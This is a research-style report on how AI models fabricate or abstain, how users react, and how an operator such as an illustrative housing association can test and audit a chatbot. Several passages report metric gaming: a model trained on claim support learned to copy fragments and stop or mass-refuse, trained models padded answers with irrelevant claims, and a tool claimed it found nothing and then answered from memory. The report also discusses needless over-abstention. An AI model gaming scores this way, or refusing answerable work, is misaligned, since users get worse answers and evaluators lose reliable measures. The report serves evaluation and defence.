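People were less satisfied with refusals than with invented answers in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study had 599 people rate 18 replies from a simulated assistant. Some replies were correct and some invented, and most groups also saw two or four refusals. Refusals with no explanation scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Invented answers scored roughly one and a half points higher, even though people rated them as less accurate than the correct ones.

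Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare. When two of 18 responses were refusals, adding a phrase such as "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

Refusals did much less damage to people's opinion of the assistant as a whole, which did not differ significantly between the groups. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the assistant that never refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones. Refusals also didn't make the remaining answers seem more accurate, so an operator can't assume that users will notice and value caution. But nobody in this experiment needed the answers or was harmed by a wrong one, as a tenant might be.

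People's reactions may also depend on how expert they feel. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions and an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

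| Participants | Adviser always advised | Adviser sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the bottom row could be chance. In the top row, abstention seems to have prevented a decline. Self-rated experts who received advice every time accepted less of it as the session went on. They also reported more mental effort. Housing officers might therefore welcome an assistant that sometimes stays silent, while tenants might not. The adviser abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment isolates the effect of silence. A real assistant that abstains well should also give better advice.

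Records of real conversations suggest some friction when assistants refuse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When people were seeking information, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 2.93 times as high after a reply containing a refusal as after other replies. The records include only people who wrote back, so they miss anyone who gave up.

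Some of those people may have opened another chatbot. The 170 active users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used 2.83 chat platforms on average, and only 17.6% used just one. Switching is therefore easy, though the survey did not measure whether refusals cause it. A tenant who switches after a refusal may do worse, because a general chatbot probably doesn't have the association's policies and may guess.

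Users respond better to clarifying questions, but may then check the answer less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat within a budget. When the assistant first asked about their preferences, people were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reviewing the answer and accepted more answers unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. If the association's assistant asks a tenant with a dog about their tenancy, it should still show the rule it applied, because the tenant may be less likely to look for a mistake.

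### Whether citations make readers more careful

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also make readers think someone has already checked it. In a live experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) attached zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, though people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

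Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from sources in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. As Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, while explanations without sources increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because Ding and colleagues measured how much people said they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues measured whether they relied on it. A source can raise trust in general and still help someone who reads it notice a particular error.

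Many readers probably don't check a chatbot's sources. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people often ignored links, and one person they interviewed admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush. However, in their survey of 1,000 AI users, reviewing the sources was among the most common ways people said they checked answers.

Assistants often invoke an authority without giving users a link to check. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the replies they analysed, but a web address in only 1.33%. Their detector for these appeals was right about two thirds of the time in a small check, so the true share may be nearer 21%. The records may also have lost some sources that users saw on screen. Even so, phrases such as "according to official guidance" seem far more common than links to the guidance, and operators should not count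 them as citations.

Showing the evidence beside the claim saves the reader a click. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts for this reason, and the quotations in the housing assistant's claim records can serve as those excerpts. In an experiment with 560 people, *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that search results lowered both people's belief in invented content and their opinion of the assistant. An operator that makes errors easier to find may therefore get worse ratings for the same answers.

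### Time and money

Each check adds model calls or lengthens outputs, and suppliers usually charge for both by the token. Prices vary by supplier and change often, so this example uses illustrative prices of £2 per million input tokens and £10 per million output tokens. The token counts are illustrative too.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic answer from retrieved passages | 4,000 | 200 | £10.00 |
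| Quotation for each claim | 0 | 300 | £3.00 |
| Answerability check before writing | 4,000 | 100 | £9.00 |
| Check that quotations support claims | 1,000 | 100 | £3.00 |
| Second answer | 4,000 | 200 | £10.00 |
| Comparison of the two answers | 500 | 50 | £1.50 |
| Total | 13,500 | 950 | £36.50 |

The second answer and the answerability check are the most expensive additions because the model has to read all the passages again. Some suppliers charge less for repeated input, which would reduce the cost. Reasoning models can cost much more, since suppliers usually charge for their reasoning as output. At these prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer would add £20 per 1,000 answers.

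All the checks together cost the association an extra £26.50 a week. The ten hours a week that staff spend on referred cases cost much more, £200 if an officer costs £20 an hour. A company that sends ten million answers a week would pay an extra £265,000 a week for the same checks, so it has a stronger reason to skip them.

A search tool that declines to return results can also increase computing use if the agent keeps searching. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the search tool sometimes returned a one-line refusal instead of passages. Search-R1, a model trained to search, then made 4.6 search calls per question instead of 2.9 in one test and 5.2 instead of 3.5 in another, but it still abstained less than 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 calls to 4.3 on one set of questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3.

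The delay depends on which steps can run at the same time. The program can request two answers at once, but an answerability check has to finish before the model starts writing, and a support check can't start until the model has finished. If those three steps take two, five and one seconds, the tenant waits eight seconds. The tenant sees none of the answer during that time, because the program can't display it until the support check has covered the full text. The program can show "Checking the repairs policy" in the meantime.

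### Why an operator may tolerate fabrication

*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an essay in which the AI model Claude argues that developers tolerate invented answers because refusals are visible and draw criticism, while invented answers look like success.

The association's own figures could mislead it in this way. Of the 200 answers it withholds each week, 120 would have been right and 80 wrong. If a quarter of the tenants who get a refusal complain, there are 50 complaints. If the assistant instead answered all 200 questions, and one in ten of the tenants who got a wrong answer noticed and complained, there would be only eight. A manager who counted complaints would conclude that switching abstention off had improved the service, even though tenants were getting 80 more wrong answers a week.

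Satisfaction scores have the same weakness, since people in the Nahar experiment preferred an invented answer to no answer. The researchers warn that training a model on such ratings may teach it to guess, which would add to the pressure from accuracy benchmarks. But their other results suggest that operators may overestimate the commercial risk, because people disliked the individual refusals without thinking much less of the assistant.

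### When declining is the more helpful act

A wrong answer that the user never reports can still do harm. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two studies, with 295 and 242 people, in which participants chose a medication after reading standard information and a reply from an AI. In the first study, more severe fabrications in the reply changed how people understood one of the risks, despite the standard information.

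Trust falls sharply when people learn that an answer was wrong. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, it dropped by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale among people who had seen a confidence indicator. Learning that an answer was right raised trust by less than half a point. The operator may also be liable for a wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

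Whether declining to answer helps the user depends on how easily they could spot a mistake in the answer and undo its effects.

| Request | Cost of declining | Cost of a wrong answer | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names for a residents' newsletter | The tenant gets no ideas | Almost none, as the tenant ignores bad names | Always answer |
| A letter about a noisy neighbour | The tenant has to write it | Invented incidents could weaken the complaint | Write a draft with blanks for the facts |
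| Office hours | The tenant has to phone | A wasted trip | Answer at a moderate threshold |
| Whether housing benefit covers a rent rise | The tenant waits for an adviser | Arrears that the tenant discovers weeks later | Quote an approved document or refer the case |

The argument for answering is strongest in brainstorming, where a suggestion doesn't have to be true and the user can judge it at a glance. The tenant asks for benefits advice because they can't judge the answer themselves. People seem to recognise this difference. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, 77% about legal matters, and only 42% about role-playing and games.

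The earlier threshold formula, (L − c)/(1 + L), gives the same result. For newsletter names, the error penalty L might be 0.1 and the penalty for declining, c, might be 0.5. The threshold is then below zero, so the assistant should always answer. For benefits advice, an L of 9 and the same c give a threshold of 85%. If declining reliably gets the tenant to an adviser, and so earns half a point instead of losing half a point, the threshold rises to 95%.

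Declining to answer isn't always the cautious choice. If a tenant smells gas, the program should show the approved safety advice at once and also refer the case.

### Making abstention less costly

A refusal frustrates the tenant less if it helps them with their next step. According to Nahar and colleagues, Wester and colleagues found that people reacted worst to brief denials and better to replies that gave information or redirected them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also studied how people perceive different kinds of refusal, though the refusals were on safety grounds.

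The partial answer about the broken boiler already tells the tenant what to do next. The program could add a link to the association's compensation policy, if there is one.

Applying strict rules only to high-stakes topics would also keep refusals rare. Suppose 50 of the association's 200 doubtful questions concern eviction, benefits or safety. If the assistant declines all 50 but answers the half of the other 150 that it is more certain about, it declines 125 questions a week instead of 200. The refusal rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, closer to the level at which explanations helped in the experiment. The comparison is loose because a tenant may ask one question a month, while the participants saw 18 replies in a row.

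The program can also limit the expensive checks to high-stakes topics. If it requests a second answer only for those questions, which make up 10% of the total, that check costs about £1.15 per 1,000 answers instead of £11.50, and a tenant who wants the office hours doesn't wait for it. But the program may misclassify a question. A tenant may write "I've had a letter from the court" without mentioning eviction, so the program should apply the strict rule whenever it can't identify the topic.

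TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) advises organisations to give users a route to a human reviewer before they act on legal, medical, financial or eligibility advice. It recommends narrowing what the chatbot covers or pausing its expansion if an organisation can't tell whether anyone checks the answers or refers the serious cases. Until the association has those controls, it could limit the chatbot to questions about repairs and office hours and send every benefits question to an adviser.

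## Testing whether an assistant fabricates less

Before letting its chatbot answer more kinds of question, the housing association needs to know whether the checks prevent fabrication or only make the chatbot answer less often. The association or an outside assessor could find out with the test below. All figures for the association are illustrative.

### Building the question set

The test questions should come from real traffic, because tenants leave things out, misspell words and ask two things at once. Staff remove the names and addresses, sort the questions into five groups, and write down what the assistant should do with each one.

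| Group | Where the questions come from | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | An officer has answered them from a current document | Answer fully, with a passage that supports each claim |
| Absent from the documents | An officer searched the documents and found no answer | Say that it found no answer and name a next step |
| File missing or damaged | Tenants sent them with an attachment, which the tester deletes, cuts short or blurs | Name the file or page it couldn't read and claim nothing about its contents |
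| Ambiguous | Two officers gave different answers until they knew more about the tenant | Ask for the missing detail, or give each answer with its condition |
| Sources in conflict | Two current documents disagree | Report both versions and pass the case to staff |

The tester has to damage files on purpose, as in any missing-input test, because only about ten uploads a week fail by themselves.

Staff should settle the correct behaviour before anyone sees a reply, since a fluent answer can persuade a grader that answering was reasonable. Peng, Choubey and colleagues wrote such rules for each type of request in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). When a request lacks a necessary detail, as in "Is a pet allowed?", they accept a refusal, a clarifying question or a reply that covers several possibilities. When a user asks a text-only system for a photo, they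 accept only a statement that it can't provide one.

They also describe a way to produce more questions that the documents don't answer. A program picks out key phrases from the documents, finds recent news about them and has a model write a question from each news story. It then searches the documents for each question and keeps the question only if none of the passages it finds contains an answer. The association could do the same with news about tenancy law.

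Asking the same question with different passages makes the results easier to interpret. Because Setiawan kept the questions the same and changed only the passages, any change in behaviour came from the passages. The association could ask the same question about boiler repairs with the full policy, with the relevant sentence deleted, and with a second policy that contradicts the first. It should start from questions that the assistant answers correctly, as Muhamed and colleagues did with leading models, so that a later failure is unlikely to be because the original question was too hard.

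A person should check every question that a model writes or alters. In the single-document version of their benchmark, Muhamed and colleagues found that models approved 91.0% of their own test items but only 82.1% of other models' items. Even after four models had unanimously approved the items, a human expert rejected about 7% of a sample from that version and 12% of a sample from the multi-document version. Errors of that size would obscure a fabrication rate of 2%. If 8 of 100 questions labelled "absent" have answers in the documents, an assistant that finds those answers could be wrongly counted as fabricating eight times.

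The association should also hold back half of the questions until the final test, for the same reason that it keeps the threshold questions out of prompt tuning.

### Six measures and how to game them

| Measure | What to count | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications per question asked | Replies with at least one fabrication, out of all questions | Refuse everything |
| Fabrications per answer given | The same replies, out of those that give an answer | Answer only the easiest questions |
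| Over-abstention | Declined questions, out of those the assistant could have answered correctly | Answer everything |
| Claim support | Claims that the cited passage fully establishes, out of all claims | Make fewer claims, or add obvious ones |
| Correct escalation | Cases needing staff or a clarifying question that got one | Escalate everything |
| Time to resolution | Time from the tenant's first message to a correct answer, or to confirmation that none exists | Close cases early |

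The first two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the current assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions and fabricates in 16 replies, while a new version answers 400 and fabricates in 12. Fabrications fall from 1.6 to 1.2 per 100 questions, but rise from 2 to 3 per 100 answers. The new version produces four fewer fabrications by answering 400 fewer questions, and the answers it gives are less reliable.

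Some published improvements depend on which questions the score counts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-ran five training methods whose developers had reported gains in factual accuracy. For one of them, KnowRL, the score on SimpleQA rose from 2.0 to 5.7, much as its developers had reported. But the trained model declined most of the questions, and the score counted only the ones it answered.

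Claim support is especially easy to inflate. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to raise the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. The share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the score for giving the expected answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The model had learned to copy a short piece of the source and stop. When the researchers penalised copying, it declined 64.5% of the questions instead. It is fine for a housing assistant to copy a policy's wording, as long as it doesn't leave out half the answer.

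An assistant can also raise its measured accuracy by padding its answers with true but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of the biographies written by another of the trained models contained claims that were well supported but irrelevant to the request. Discarding irrelevant claims lowered the measured accuracy of every method that produced long answers by 4 to 15 percentage points. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the same problem in a model trained with rewards for accuracy and detail. Adding a reward for relevance largely fixed it. The association should therefore also count how many parts of each question the assistant answered correctly, and ignore claims that answer none of them.

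A reply can also decline and then answer anyway: "The policy doesn't mention compensation, but landlords usually pay £10 a day." A grader who searches for phrases like "doesn't mention" will count this as a correct abstention, even though the £10 is a fabrication for the association. *MARO* (2026), a test of question answering over Korean policy reports, puts such replies in a separate "hedge" category.

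Over-abstention should be measured only on questions the assistant would otherwise have answered correctly, because declining a question it would have got wrong is no loss. Setiawan first recorded which questions each model answered correctly with good passages, and counted needless refusals only among those. The association can identify these questions for its own assistant by running the answerable ones with its gates switched off.

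For escalation, the association also needs to measure what share of handoffs and clarifying questions were necessary, because otherwise an assistant that escalates everything will score 100%. Measuring time to resolution requires real or role-playing tenants, since replaying stored questions doesn't show how long a person would wait. A case that gets a wrong answer should stay open until somebody corrects it, or an assistant that guesses will appear to be the fastest.

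*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, concludes that no single measure captures all aspects of performance. One of the combined scores it lists is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions, which is the same as setting the error penalty L to 1. The association can calculate such a score with its own L, but should publish the separate counts beside it.

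The test also needs to weight the groups of questions by how often they occur. Suppose a normal week brings 1,000 questions, and the assistant fabricates on 1% of the 810 answerable ones, 12% of the 100 whose answers are absent, 20% of the 10 with a bad file, 4% of the 50 ambiguous ones and 10% of the 30 with conflicting sources. The simple average of these rates is 9.4%, but tenants receive about 27 fabrications that week, a rate of 2.7%.

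### Crediting the right pattern

If the association switches on all three patterns together and fabrications fall, it won't know which one to keep. Each pattern should have its own switch, so the tester can run the same questions through every combination. The model version, documents and graders stay the same throughout.

| Patterns switched on | Fabrications per 100 questions | Right answers lost per 100 questions |
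|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Abstention only | 5 | 7 |
| Source-pinning only | 4 | 3 |
| Escalation only | 8 | 1 |
| Abstention and source-pinning | 2.5 | 9 |
| Abstention and escalation | 4 | 8 |
| Source-pinning and escalation | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 9 |

In these illustrative results, abstention looks valuable by itself because it prevents five fabrications per 100 questions. When it is added to the other two patterns, it prevents only one more, because they already catch most of the same errors, and it loses another five right answers. Adding it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right one does good. A log of which gate blocked each reply would not show this, because it can't record what another gate would have caught.

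Testing source-pinning takes one extra run, in which the model still copies out quotations but the program doesn't check them. If fabrications fall just as far as they do with the check, the instruction to quote caused the drop and the check added little. The tester can also examine the gates without the assistant. For example, they can run the verbatim check on 300 genuine quotations and 300 with one word or figure altered, then count how many genuine ones it rejects and how many altered ones it accepts.

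Some of the differences will be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. The association can likewise run one combination twice. If the two results differ by a point, a one-point advantage for another combination is weak evidence that the other is better.

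Other people's results can't replace this test. When Amatya and colleagues applied all five training methods to the same starting model, they found almost no significant improvement over the untrained version, and two of the methods lowered accuracy on one set of questions by about 18 and 25 points. Peng and colleagues tried 27 combinations of search tools, models and prompts on four document collections, and no combination was best on all four.

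### How many questions the test needs

An assistant that fabricates nothing in a test may still have a fabrication rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no fabrications in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials and a true rate of about 1%, that chance is 5%, so a clean run of 300 still allows a true rate of about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n.

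If the 300 questions include 60 from each group, a run with no fabrications is still consistent with a rate of up to 3/60, or 5%, in any one group. An association that wants to promise a rate below 1% for failed uploads needs to test 300 failed uploads and find no fabrications.

Comparing two versions takes a different calculation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of questions answered wrongly before and after a change. The number of questions needed for each version is about

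n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. For a fall from 10% to 2%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or about 135 questions for each version.

| Fall in questions answered wrongly | Questions for each version |
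|---|---|
| 10% to 2% | about 135 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 5% to 2% | about 585 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |

The formula is an approximation and is least accurate when errors are few. With 135 questions, the improved version would make only two or three errors, so an exact test would need closer to 160 questions. The table also shows that improvement is harder to detect in an assistant that already makes few errors. Detecting a halving of a 2% error rate takes about five times as many questions as detecting a halving of a 10% rate.

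*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends running the same questions through both versions, which is more efficient than using different questions for each. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong then affect the comparison. Suppose the new version corrects 12 answers and spoils 2. If neither version were better, each of those 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

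All these calculations, like the threshold calculation, assume that errors are independent. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) explains that precision depends on the number of sources the questions come from as well as the number of questions. Suppose the association writes ten questions on each of 30 documents, and errors on the same document have a correlation of 0.2. The standard adjustment divides the number of questions by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 300 questions are equivalent to about 107 independent ones. A test with no errors would then be consistent with a true rate as high as 2.8%, instead of 1%. Asking one question on each of 300 topics would be better, if the association has that many.

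Asking the same question five times provides less evidence than asking five different questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for calculating error margins, margins that account for repeated answers can be more than three times as wide as the ones usually reported.

### Checking the model that grades the replies

Eight combinations run on 300 questions produce 2,400 replies, too many for officers to read in full. A second model can act as judge and grade them, but the association has to measure how often it is wrong. Peng and colleagues found that three model judges agreed with human labels on whether a reply was acceptable in only 81% to 84% of cases. An international network of government AI institutes recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample (NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026)).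 Two officers should grade the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's, then settle their disagreements.

The judge's sensitivity is the share of fabricated replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound replies that it passes. Suppose these are 90% and 95%, and the assistant fabricates in 2% of replies. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge flags 18 of the 20 fabrications and also 49 of the 980 sound replies. The measured fabrication rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

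A correction from medical screening, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 / 0.85, which is 2%. Without the correction, a real fall from 10% to 2% would appear as a fall from 13.5% to 6.7%, and the association would think fabrication had halved when it had fallen by four fifths.

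The correction is only as accurate as the two figures it uses. If the specificity is actually 97%, the same reported rate implies 4.3% fabrication, while at 93% the formula gives a result just below zero. An estimate of specificity based on 200 sound replies can easily be off by two percentage points, so when fabrications are rare, most of the human grading should go into measuring specificity.

Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, allowing for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the association wants to show that fabrication is below 4%. Officers grade 500 replies and find 10 fabrications, and a judge with the sensitivity and specificity above grades another 5,000. Under the paper's formula, the assistant passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 6.6% of those 5,000 replies.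 At 6.7% it narrowly fails, even though the true fabrication rate is 2%. Yet the officers' 500 grades would have been enough on their own, since 10 fabrications in 500 give an upper limit of about 3.4%. Feng and colleagues likewise find that a judge improves on human grading alone only when it is accurate enough.

A better use for this judge is to choose which replies officers read. If they read the 67 replies it flags in every 1,000, they will find 18 of the 20 fabrications in a small fraction of the time needed to read all 1,000. They should also read a random sample of the replies it passes, to estimate how many fabrications it misses.

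The choice of judge can affect the result more than the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each roughly halved the margin of error, at nine times the cost. Several judges can still miss the same errors, so averaging their scores doesn't replace the human grades.

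### Auditing after launch

Tests before launch can't anticipate everything users will do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with specialists. How often to monitor and how much of it to automate remain open questions, so the association will have to set its own schedule.

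An officer could start by reading 25 random conversations a week and checking each claim against the documents. The sample must come from all conversations, because complaints and flagged replies leave out the fabrications that nobody noticed. If the officer finds no fabrications in twelve weeks, the 300 conversations support the same 1% limit as a clean test, provided nothing changed in the meantime.

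Small weekly samples are slow to reveal a problem. If fabrication rises to 5%, a sample of 25 has a 72% chance of containing at least one case. One case may be bad luck, but at a normal rate of 1%, two or more would appear in only about 2.6% of weeks, so two is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The association can also sample extra conversations that involve evictions or attachments, as long as it reports them separately or weights them by their share of traffic.

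When a document changes, the tester should rerun the questions it affects. Each question should carry the identifier and version of the document that answers it, so that when staff revise the repairs policy, for example, a program can list the affected questions. An officer then updates the expected answers before anyone runs the test. If the new policy sets compensation for lost heating, a question from the "absent" group becomes answerable, and a refusal that used to be correct is now over-abstention. The tester should also include some questions about other documents, because a new file can push the right passage out of the search results.

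The association should repeat the whole test for each new model version, running the old and new versions in the same week on the same questions with the same grading rules. It also needs fresh human grades for the new model's replies, because a judge may be good at spotting one model's errors and poor at spotting another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges grade using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, correcting both models' results with a single set of judge error rates gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was more accurate.

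Finding "no significant difference" doesn't establish that the new version is as safe as the old one. If each version fabricates on 6 of 300 separate questions, the true difference could still be about two percentage points either way. The association should decide beforehand how large an increase it would accept, and switch only if the whole margin of error falls below that. If the supplier allows it, the association should also fix the model version in its software so that the model doesn't change before the test.

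## Evidence from assistants in use

A test set contains only the questions its tester thought to include, but people using a deployed assistant ask it muddled questions, act on its answers and occasionally end up in court because of them. Evidence about deployed assistants comes in four grades.

| Grade | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | Someone switches a pattern on and off in one product and compares the answers | The result may hold only for that product |
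| Independent audit | Outsiders put questions to finished products | They can't see which part of a product caused a result |
| Operator's own figures | The company or agency measures its own product | It chooses the questions, the measure and what to publish |
| Incident | Someone reports a particular failure | It proves that the failure can happen, but not how often |

None of the legal, government or customer service evidence below is a controlled comparison. The audits come closest, because they used the same questions to test several products.

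### Audits of legal research tools

Legal research tools search collections of cases and statutes and cite what they find, which is a basic form of source-pinning. In 2023, the vendor Casetext described this method as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested such claims in the first preregistered evaluation of these products and found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

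The audit also included GPT-4, a general-purpose model. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on 33% and Lexis+ AI on 17%. These were finished products that differed in many ways, so the audit can't separate the effect of citing sources from that of searching a good legal database.

The 43% is a fairer comparison for the 17% to 33% than the higher figure writers often cite for general-purpose models, because the higher figure comes from an earlier study with different questions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), for example, gives it as at least 58%.

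Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who tracks AI errors in court cases, calls the audit "an old and outdated study" in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). He points out that Magesh and Surani acknowledged that they had not tested newer models, and he considers today's tools much better.

A later Stanford audit still found serious errors, although on a harder task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular American states have particular unemployment insurance laws. They tested the features that Westlaw and Lexis sell for surveying the law of all 50 states, along with STARA, a research tool that some of the team had helped build. They also report results for the best ordinary retrieval system from an earlier study.

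| Tool | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but made opposite kinds of error. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment pay. Alaska has no law allowing this, but Westlaw AI answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the state's code. Those sections exist, so only a check of whether they supported the claim would have caught the error. Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list, although Alabama does have such a law, and a lawyer would naturally read the omission as a "no". A survey tool therefore needs to distinguish "I found no such law" from "there is no such law".

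The comparison has some weaknesses. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so Afane and colleagues had to cut background that they gave the other systems. The answer key, compiled by government lawyers, also had gaps. It listed ten states with programmes that help unemployed people start a business, and STARA found five more. The researchers put STARA's accuracy at 92% after correcting for such gaps, but they didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools. Some of those tools' apparent errors may also be gaps in the key, so STARA's uncorrected 83% is the figure to compare with theirs.

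### Legal tools against ChatGPT with web search

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, an audit that compared the legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage with ChatGPT, which could search the web. Law firms supplied 200 research questions and reference answers for the test. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had produced them.

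ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, the same as the average for the three legal tools. The legal tools scored 6 points higher for backing their answers with relevant and valid sources. Restricting a tool to a legal database therefore seems to have improved its citations more than its accuracy. The restriction also had a drawback, since ChatGPT gave better-sourced answers to questions that needed the latest information.

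The four products rarely abstained. Midpage and ChatGPT each responded eight times that they couldn't find the right documents, Alexi did so twice, and Counsel Stack never did. Those 18 abstentions were roughly 2% of about 800 answers. The products lost far more marks for wrong and incomplete answers than they could have lost for abstaining. ChatGPT also tended to report that it couldn't find a judgment and then answer from memory, which sometimes earned it partial marks. Under the rules proposed earlier for the housing association's test, such an unsupported answer would count as a fabrication.

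One question named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. Three of the four AI products, and the lawyers Vals AI had hired for comparison, noticed the error and answered under the right law. That is encouraging, but it is only one question, which Vals AI left out of the scores.

The published scores may also overstate how well the industry's products perform. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw their products before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

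People without a lawyer may get worse answers than these audits suggest. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure the best case because an expert has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. When they rewrote law exam questions to resemble what unrepresented people write, three models did worse. This matters for housing because 98% of tenants in New York eviction proceedings in 2013 had no lawyer. The illustrative housing association shouldn't expect 80% accuracy on tenants' legal questions just because a similar product achieved it on questions from law firms.

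### How small error rates add up in long documents

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, has published a much lower error rate than any of these audits. Its *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* reports errors in about one in 500 claims for Harvey's assistant, compared with one in 150 for Claude and one in 75 for Gemini. These are the company's own figures from 2024, on its own test. Harvey counted only factual claims that a source could disprove, and left out errors such as misunderstanding the request.

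A rate per claim also looks much smaller than a rate per answer. If each claim has a 1 in 500 chance of being false and errors are independent, a document with 100 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim. With 500 claims, the chance is 63%.

In September 2026, Roshi Sharma published an exchange in which a user asked Harvey for an authoritative guide to the UK rules on promoting cryptoassets. Sharma leads a law practice for crypto businesses, according to a speaker profile on Sessionize. Harvey produced a 58-page guide. A review then found numerous errors, including mistakes about who may approve a promotion and which exemptions apply. The guide also cited a rule as the source of the required risk warning, but that rule, though real, is about incentives. When challenged, Harvey's assistant acknowledged the errors and gave reasons for them.

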